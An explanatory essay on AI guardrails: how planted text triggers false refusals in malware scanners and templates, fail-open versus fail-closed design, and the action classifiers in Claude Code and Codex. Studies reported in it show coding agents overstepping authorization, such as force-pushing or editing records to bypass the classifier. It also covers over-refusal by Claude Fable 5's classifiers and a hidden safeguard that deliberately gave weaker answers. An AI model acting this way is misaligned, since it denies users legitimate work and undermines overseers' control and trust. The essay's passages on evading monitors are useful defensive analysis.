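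Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude blocked it in every setup, and Gemini blocked it when called by a program but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model started to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety layer replaced its answer with a refusal.

SC Media reports that the security company Socket found similar text in malicious Python packages. ESET, another security company, found it in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET doesn't report whether the text stopped a scanner. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes the trick as practical only against systems that rely on a model first, because ordinary malware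 rules still work.

This case involves two guardrails. The scanner protects the developer's computer, and the safety layer protects the model inside the scanner. When the safety layer blocks the request, the scanner gets no verdict on the package. If the scanner's code treats a missing answer as "nothing found", it fails open and the malware gets through. Failing closed works well here. The scanner can hold the package until a conventional tool or a person has examined it, as Cohen advises. The planted text is also good evidence against the package, since honest programmers have little reason to include it.

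### Why failing closed doesn't help a blocked user

Neither failing open nor failing closed helps the user with the doctored template. The guardrail returns "unsafe" on time and in the right format, so the application blocks the request and never runs its error-handling code. A retry produces the same answer because the added words are still there. Even the AISIX gateway, which records outages separately from ordinary blocks, would count these as ordinary blocks. If the application fails open, a crash would be better for the user because the request would go through.

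A second guardrail of a different make can help against some versions of the attack. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 66% of requests and the original Llama Guard block 28%, but it made GPT-4o block less than 1%. Altered pictures that worked against one image guardrail worked against the others less than 4% of the time. These attacks exploit quirks of a particular model. A second model would often refuse too when given Li and colleagues' documents, because they exploit rules that many models share.

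Blocking only when two guardrails both flag a request can also let more harmful requests through. If each guardrail misses 5% of them, the application could miss up to 10%. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer avoids these extra misses, but gives attackers a way to flood the reviewers, which a later section covers.

### Watching the block rate

Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to inspect the whole chain from template to model by hand. An operator can also monitor for such failures automatically. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly blocks about 50 of them (0.5%). On a typical day, chance would move that number by about seven. If a doctored template reaches 1% of the requests and the guardrail blocks 97% of those, the daily total rises to about 147, far more than chance would explain.

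An attack on one person is much easier to miss. A victim who sends 20 requests a day adds about 19 blocks, and a total of 69 could pass for a busy day. But that person goes from one block every ten days to 19 in one day. The operator therefore needs to count blocks by user and by template version as well as in total.

Systems that search documents need a separate count of refusals for each subject, because a planted document may affect only one question. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the planted documents never turned up in searches for other questions. Counting refusals also misses the attacks studied in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), in which planted documents spoil answers without causing an open refusal.

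A jump in blocks could also come from someone trying to misuse the service, so the operator has to find the cause, for example by rerunning the guardrail on the blocked requests without the template. If many unrelated requests become "safe", the template is probably the cause. The application must then remove the suspect text from what it sends to the model as well as from the guardrail's copy. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a harmful instruction in text that the guardrail doesn't check but the model still receives.

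The equivalent test for documents is to repeat the question with a different document left out each time, which takes five extra runs if the system normally uses five documents. This should work better than asking the model to reconsider, because the model doesn't have to judge the planted document's reason for refusing. When Li and colleagues added a second check on each refusal, GPT-5.2's refusal rate on one collection fell only from 76.3% to 75.9%, because that reason seemed plausible. Leaving out one document at a time can still fail if the attacker plants two. A person should also look at the suspect document before the system discards it, since some documents really are dangerous.

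Operators can also look for the weakness before an attack, but ordinary tests don't reveal it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the Llama Guard family wrongly blocked almost no harmless prompts, though it missed 78% to 96% of harmful ones. Even on 339 harmless prompts chosen for their suspicious words, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one and Llama Guard 4 flagged three, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). The 97.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured is more than 300 times Llama Guard 3's rate on those prompts. A useful test report would give the false-positive rate both on clean data and with text tuned against that guardrail. Testers would need to repeat the second measurement for each new version, since Llama Guard's resistance declined between versions.

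### The pressure to loosen the guardrail

Defending a guardrail against an attack that causes false positives can make it miss more harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses that other researchers had designed to stop attacks that get harmful requests past a model. One makes random changes to the text before the check, and the other adds protective text tuned to counter the attack. Both made the false-positive attack less effective. But with the second defense, and with one form of the first, the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests on normal traffic and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

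A false-positive rate of 10% can be worse than the attack. Over a million requests, it causes about 100,000 wrong blocks, while a doctored template that reaches 1% of those requests causes about 9,700.

Raising the threshold is quicker than installing a defense, and an operator with many angry customers has good reason to do it. The share of blocks that are correct may also seem to justify it. That share was only 1.9% in the first section's example, and the template attack would lower it to about 0.6%. The guardrail would look about a third as reliable, although its performance on everyone else's requests wouldn't have changed.

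Loosening a guardrail can let through much more harmful text. Qwen Guard, for example, missed more than three times as much when its "controversial" label counted as safe. An operator who made that change during an attack would let through the extra harmful text from every user. The change might not end the attack, because the guardrail could be labeling the altered requests "unsafe" rather than "controversial".

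An attacker could therefore cause false alarms, wait for the operator to loosen the guardrail, and then send harmful requests. None of the malware cases involved this, and it would take patience. But other attackers would also benefit while the guardrail was loosened. Shi and colleagues warn that users may similarly switch off safety features out of frustration.

The operator can reduce this risk by keeping blocks traced to a planted source out of the data used to set the threshold. If customers need relief before the source is found, temporarily exempting the affected template or document collection is less risky than loosening the threshold for everyone. The exemption should apply only to low-risk requests and expire automatically, because people may easily forget it once the complaints stop.

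## Claude Code auto mode: block, retry, then ask a person

Operators have less reason to loosen a guardrail when its false positives cause little disruption. Anthropic limits that disruption in its coding agent, Claude Code, by returning each block to the agent, which can then look for another way to do the job. The user gets involved only after repeated blocks. Anthropic introduced this arrangement, called auto mode, in March 2026, and it is now the default for interactive sessions.

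### What the classifier checks

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve almost every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and some switched them off, which let the agent do anything. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second model, the classifier, which checks actions before they run.

The classifier skips read-only actions, such as searching files, and specific commands that the user has approved in advance. It also skips edits to files in the project folder, because the user can undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad advance approvals, such as permission to run any Python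 program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier follows an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few wait for the slower second stage.

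The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. This also closes the route Zhou and colleagues used to stall a judge. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine where that ID came from.

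### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on its own employees' work and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only actions that the first has flagged, so it can only lift blocks. Lifting a block reduces false positives if the action is harmless and increases misses if it isn't. Judging by these figures, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

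The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. With so few actions, 17% is only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may also misread a request in the same way.

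Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 checked actions, the second stage lets through about 10 more dangerous ones and avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks. By the expected-cost rule, that is a good trade if a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block only causes a five-second retry, 780 of them add up to about an hour of delay, which is worth accepting to save a company's database.

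The better argument for the second stage is that, without it, frequent wrong blocks would keep bringing in the user. A session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

### Three blocks in a row

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code asks the user to approve the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes.

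In March, Claude Code ended the run at this point if nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked in unattended runs, but the agent keeps working.

Some wrong blocks are almost inevitable in a long session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 checked actions is

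1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

A guardrail that stopped at the first block would therefore needlessly interrupt more than half of such sessions. The chance of wrongly blocking three particular actions in a row is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. The chance of such a run anywhere in a session of 200 actions is about 1 in 79,000.

Three blocks in a row therefore almost certainly share a cause. The agent may be repeatedly trying something dangerous, or the classifier may lack a fact about the user's work, such as that a storage server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic considers missing information the usual cause. In either case, another retry is unlikely to help, but the user may immediately know which cause it is.

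The limit also restricts how many times an agent can try something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, because the classifier often returns the same result for the same action. But the agent can vary the action, and an unattended agent can now continue after reaching the limit. The March rule was safer in that respect, but it also ended long jobs over a missing fact.

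### When the classifier gives no verdict

Auto mode fails closed in most of the situations that Anthropic documents.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | Withholds the action; the agent usually tries again |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Withholds the action |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Withholds the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks |
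| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, or withholds the action if nobody is present |
| The classifier can't review the work of a subagent (a helper that does part of the task) | Passes on the subagent's report with a note to verify it |

The last case fails open, but with a warning. That seems reasonable, because the classifier checks most risky actions the main agent takes in response to the report.

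During a classifier outage, the agent can still read files and edit the project, because neither depends on the classifier. Failing closed is therefore less disruptive here than in a chatbot that needs a verdict on every message.

Blocking actions when the classifier fails can still be disruptive. In versions before 2.1.216, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every checked action until Claude Code renewed the login. Claude Code now renews the login and retries the check.

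Claude Code also distinguishes a missing verdict from a judgment that an action is dangerous. The user sees a note that the action didn't run because the check had no usable answer. If a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request, Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe. Those refusals no longer count toward the limits of three and 20. However, the list of recently denied actions omits both these refusals and unreadable replies, so users who rely on it won't see them.

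Anthropic can now also run the check on its own servers as part of the agent's normal requests. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent. Earlier versions had no such limit, so during an outage an agent could keep proposing actions that could not run.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how failing closed can distort a comparison between classifiers. The researchers recorded actions from Claude Code and resubmitted them with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier. The stronger model missed 1 of 24 overreaching actions, down from 10, but wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions from another test, up from 23.

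Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block. Someone who looked only at the misses would conclude that the stronger model had better judgment.

### How well people do the same job

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

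The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do object to some things they are asked to read. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

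The testers may have been less careful than ordinary developers, since they were working on somebody else's project with nothing of their own at risk. But even if ordinary developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

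All these figures come from the company that sells the product and describe only that product. They don't show that any automated check would do better than a person.

### Whether asking the user is stricter

When auto mode pauses, the action can't run until the user approves it. The prompt can make it easier for a dangerous action to run, though the rule is stricter on paper, because the user may approve an action that the classifier has just blocked.

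In the tester experiment, testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users responded the same way when asked after three blocks, they would approve most of the dangerous actions that auto mode had stopped.

The real share is probably somewhat lower. Auto mode users see few prompts, so they should behave more like the testers early in a session, who still approved about 83% of dangerous commands. A prompt that follows several blocks is also unusual enough to attract attention. Anthropic hasn't reported how often users approve these prompts.

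The user often has information that the classifier lacks, and approving is right when that missing information caused the blocks. But people approve nearly everything. Suppose half of the runs of three blocks involve a dangerous action, and users approve 86% of the dangerous actions and 97% of the harmless ones. An approval then lowers the chance that the action is dangerous only from 50% to 47%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. A refusal is much more informative, because people refuse so rarely.

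Asking a person about every action would not help much either. The classifier missed 116 commands in the experiment, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have brought back all the prompts.

A company can write deny rules for actions that should never run. These rules apply in every mode, so a tired user can't approve a forbidden command at a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use them to block actions such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The classifier should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

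Users can also lift some of Claude Code's blocks by approving the action in a message to the agent, which takes more thought than answering a prompt. The message has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch (a separate line of work in the project). A person who has to type the branch's name is more likely to notice if it is the wrong one. Claude Code could require the same kind of message after three blocks, when a single keystroke is most likely to let something dangerous through.

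### A stress test with vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks that involved canceling computing jobs, restarting services, or deleting stored files or code branches. The purpose of each request was clear, but many were vague about the target. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some of the jobs belonged to other people.

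The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of these unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized ones (20%).

Many of the misses were actions that skipped the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the record directly, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Version control can't restore a computing job that stopped because of such an edit, even though it can restore the edited file.

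The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did check. It missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (32%).

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work. Their test also covered only actions that exceed a request, leaving out data leaks, which the classifier catches much more reliably. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, the classifier missed only 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. A guardrail can detect a leaked password from the action alone, but it needs ownership information to detect that a job belongs to somebody else.

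The branch results are harder to attribute to unusual tasks. Auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorized actions in the branch tasks, although Anthropic's March post lists deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up among the actions auto mode should block.

Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. During the runs, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions (54%). Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. When they resubmitted Claude Code's 24 actions in two later rounds, its classifier missed 10 and then 16. The same action can be classified differently on another try, so a limit on retries is more important.

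The researchers also found a reason for the high miss rates. Of the 143 overreaching actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user had never said so.

Even so, Anthropic's classifier should have blocked a guess about whose files to delete, because its instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But applying that rule strictly would also block many correct guesses, and the classifier was already blocking 37% of the permitted actions in these tasks.

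Stating the rule worked much better. The researchers added one statement to each request, naming the permitted owner, environment and part of the project, then rechecked the same actions.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Wrong blocks, original request | Wrong blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
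| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Unlike changing the threshold, adding the statement reduced both kinds of error. It also helped the agents, which proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the statement.

The statements were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. A real user would probably forget some limits, though a team can write its usual ones into Claude Code's project instructions file, which both the agent and the classifier read.

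### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and no network access by default. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, but a second Codex agent reviews requests to act outside it.

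In an illustration of use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, it would ask the user 720 times.

The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code users approve. But it denied 90.3% of the invented overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which was measured on real overreaching actions.

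Codex also fails closed. According to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the note that accompanied an early version of the code, the reviewer denies the action if it times out, fails to start, returns malformed output or hits any other error. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action is unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan.

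Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer can see the results of the agent's tool calls and look up further information. Yang and colleagues tested whether seeing tool results helps, using the same checking procedure with several models. Adding the results didn't reduce misses overall with the original requests. When the requests stated the limits, it cut misses from 9% to 2%, because the results showed who owned each job. But seeing the results also exposes the reviewer to any text planted in them.

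The Codex reviewer also approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorized. In one round of tests with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 overreaching actions a low rating for authorization. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material the agents read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is weak evidence of how much auto mode helps, because only about 0.1% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Auto-review made a larger measured difference, since 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access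 and no reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit suits very long sessions better than Claude Code's limit of 20 denials in total, because occasional wrong blocks will eventually add up to 20 even if the agent behaves well.

The user can then approve a denied action for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A careless approval in Codex therefore still has to pass the reviewer, whereas in Claude Code the user's answer to the prompt decides whether the action runs.

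## Claude Fable 5: sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A coding agent blocked by auto mode can look for another way to do the job, but a person whose chatbot question is wrongly blocked usually goes without an answer. Anthropic chose a compromise for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When a guardrail flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

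### What happens to a flagged request

The classifiers are separate models that check every request and can stop an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything Fable reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. The cybersecurity check on a later model, Opus 5, has two stages, much like auto mode's. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small classifier reads Opus 5's internal activity on every request, and a second model judges whatever the classifier flags.

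What the user sees depends on how they reach Fable. The table draws on the help page and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An API is the interface that other companies' programs use to call the model.

| Route to Fable | After a flag | Trace left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | Opus answers | A notice, and a label on the answer |
| Anthropic's apps, with switching turned off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model | The pause |
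| API, by default | Fable refuses | A reason for the refusal |
| API, with fallback set up | Opus answers | A record of the switch in the response |

The API sends a refusal with the success code 200, so a program that checks only the code could mistake the refusal for an answer, as it could with Azure's filter.

In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so one wrong flag can affect many later questions unless the user edits the message that caused it.

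An attacker could also plant text in a web page to switch Fable's users to Opus, as in the false-positive attacks described earlier, but those users would still get answers. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally resistant to hostile instructions, so the switch alone shouldn't make an agent much easier to hijack.

### Why a fallback is neither open nor closed

A fallback gives the user an answer, as failing open would, but withholds the riskiest capability, as failing closed would. Suppose one flagged request in 100 is harmful, and a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. Over 100 flagged requests, refusing leaves 99 harmless users without answers. Falling back is about as bad for those users as 10 refusals, plus whatever harm Opus helps the one harmful user do. Falling back is therefore better unless that harm is worse than about 89 refusals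 of harmless users.

A serious cyberattack is far worse than 89 refusals, so the weaker model must give attackers little dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic found that Fable's scores on cybersecurity tests fell to about Opus 4.8's level when the classifiers and fallback were on. Opus also has its own safeguards and can refuse requests.

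As long as Anthropic offers Opus to everyone, an attacker can simply choose it from the menu, so refusing a flagged request outright withholds very little that falling back to Opus would provide.

A user with a harmless request loses less from a fallback than from a refusal, so Anthropic can also flag more requests. It sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

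The help page doesn't explain what happens when a classifier crashes or times out. Falling back to Opus would be a sensible default then too, because it is safer than letting Fable answer unchecked and less disruptive than refusing everyone. But a classifier outage would send all of Fable's traffic to Opus at once, so Anthropic would need enough spare capacity to handle it.

### How 5% of sessions can be all of someone's work

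At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. It acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests, but didn't publish how many fallbacks were mistakes. Since harmful requests are rare, most of the fallbacks were probably mistakes.

The average also hides large differences between users. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology, and the classifiers flag all of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4%, which fits Anthropic's figure, but a biologist gets a fallback in every session about biology. The security company CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* makes the same point ("that 5% is the job") about security work.

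The biology classifier was especially broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a fallback. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester that compares models on professional tasks, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

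The GPQA scores also show how well the fallback can work. The gap between them means that, for at least 38% of the questions, Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. Even if Fable also refused every other question it failed to answer correctly, Opus got about 85% of the refused questions right. A student with exam questions would therefore lose little, but a researcher whose project needs Fable's extra ability would lose much more, because the fallback withholds that ability.

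Fallbacks also made it hard for testers to tell which model they were testing. Artificial Analysis, whose guardrail comparison appears in the first section, found that Opus had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published a score that combined both models' results. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

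On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Opus sometimes took over from Fable partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone, 17.6% on tasks that involved Opus, and 22.0% overall. The testers put the share of refused tasks at about 35%, but these pass rates imply that Opus took part in only about 15%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* doesn't explain the difference.

A blended score is right for a customer who will use Fable with the fallback on, but it misleads someone who wants to know how capable the underlying model is, for example to judge how dangerous it could be. Neither kind of score stays valid for long, because Anthropic can retrain the classifiers at any time.

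### Security work

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

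Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't report how many more.

Anthropic said the technique hadn't given anyone a new ability, since every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Blocking it therefore did little to hinder attackers, while every developer who used Fable risked extra fallbacks. The classifier may still have been worth it to get Fable back online, and a wider margin also makes more serious bypasses harder. Companies can be pushed to tighten a guardrail by a single public miss, as happened here, or to loosen one by many false positives.

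Some security teams think the guardrails were already too tight. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, which can help the attacker during a live incident. Bianco's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The switch delayed its response.

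Bianco doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay lasted, so the case isn't direct evidence about Fable. A fallback would have helped if the weaker model hadn't also refused. But Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity safeguards, so a defender could be blocked twice.

The case exposes a weakness in how classifiers weigh harms. A wrong block delays a student by a few minutes, but it could cause a company under attack to lose its customers' data. Either of them could send the same request to explain a piece of malware, and a classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish between them.

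Bianco also argues that attackers use models with fewer restrictions, and that freely downloadable models have closed most of the gap with the best commercial ones. If so, Fable's safeguards keep little from attackers, and defenders lose little by switching to a downloadable model. A larger gap would make the safeguards more useful against attackers, but it would also make each wrong block more harmful to defenders. Whatever the size of the gap, switching models during an incident takes time. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have another model ready.

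### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable also launched with a safeguard against requests to help develop the most advanced language models. Anthropic worried that such help would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate protections. When a request triggered this safeguard, Fable gave a deliberately worse answer without notifying the user, instead of falling back to Opus.

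thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description. Anthropic planned to limit Fable by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals, or adding a small trained component. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to catch many variations of a forbidden request, which takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because people testing it can't easily tell whether they triggered it. Anthropic could therefore release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

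Each false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden, so that reasoning makes sense only if the aim is simply to have fewer of them. A researcher who gets a visible fallback knows to rephrase the question or use another model. With the hidden safeguard, the same researcher might follow weakened advice for weeks, or abandon a good idea because the experiment failed. The hidden safeguard also affects the other 99.97% of traffic, because nobody could be sure whether a poor answer was a mistake or had been deliberately weakened. Anthropic also relies on users to report wrong blocks, and they can't report blocks they never learn of.

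Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried that the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

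Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. Like other flagged requests, those that trigger it now fall back to an Opus model. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but gave no estimate.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so. A visible fallback leaves that advantage in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the secrecy a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models.

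Anthropic has since started charging for some requests that Fable refuses before writing anything, which is another way to discourage probing. According to Anthropic's help page, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where Anthropic's false-positive rates were lowest as of September. Cybersecurity refusals of this kind are free, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier is wrong more often. Legitimate users still pay for some wrong refusals, but they know when they have been refused.

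### Reopening biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that Fable began with almost all biology blocked because dangerous biology is hard to distinguish from useful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the disease-causing organism, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone who wants to build a weapon can also describe the work as ordinary research.

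Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapons, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. In one exercise for the System Card, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists produced better plans than all three teams with plant disease specialists. This suggests that the model can substitute for some rare expertise, although the evidence is weak because there were only six teams.

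Anthropic's older classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company no longer thought they were enough. Building a precise new classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, so Anthropic used a crude one, which let programmers and lawyers use Fable immediately but made it less useful to biologists.

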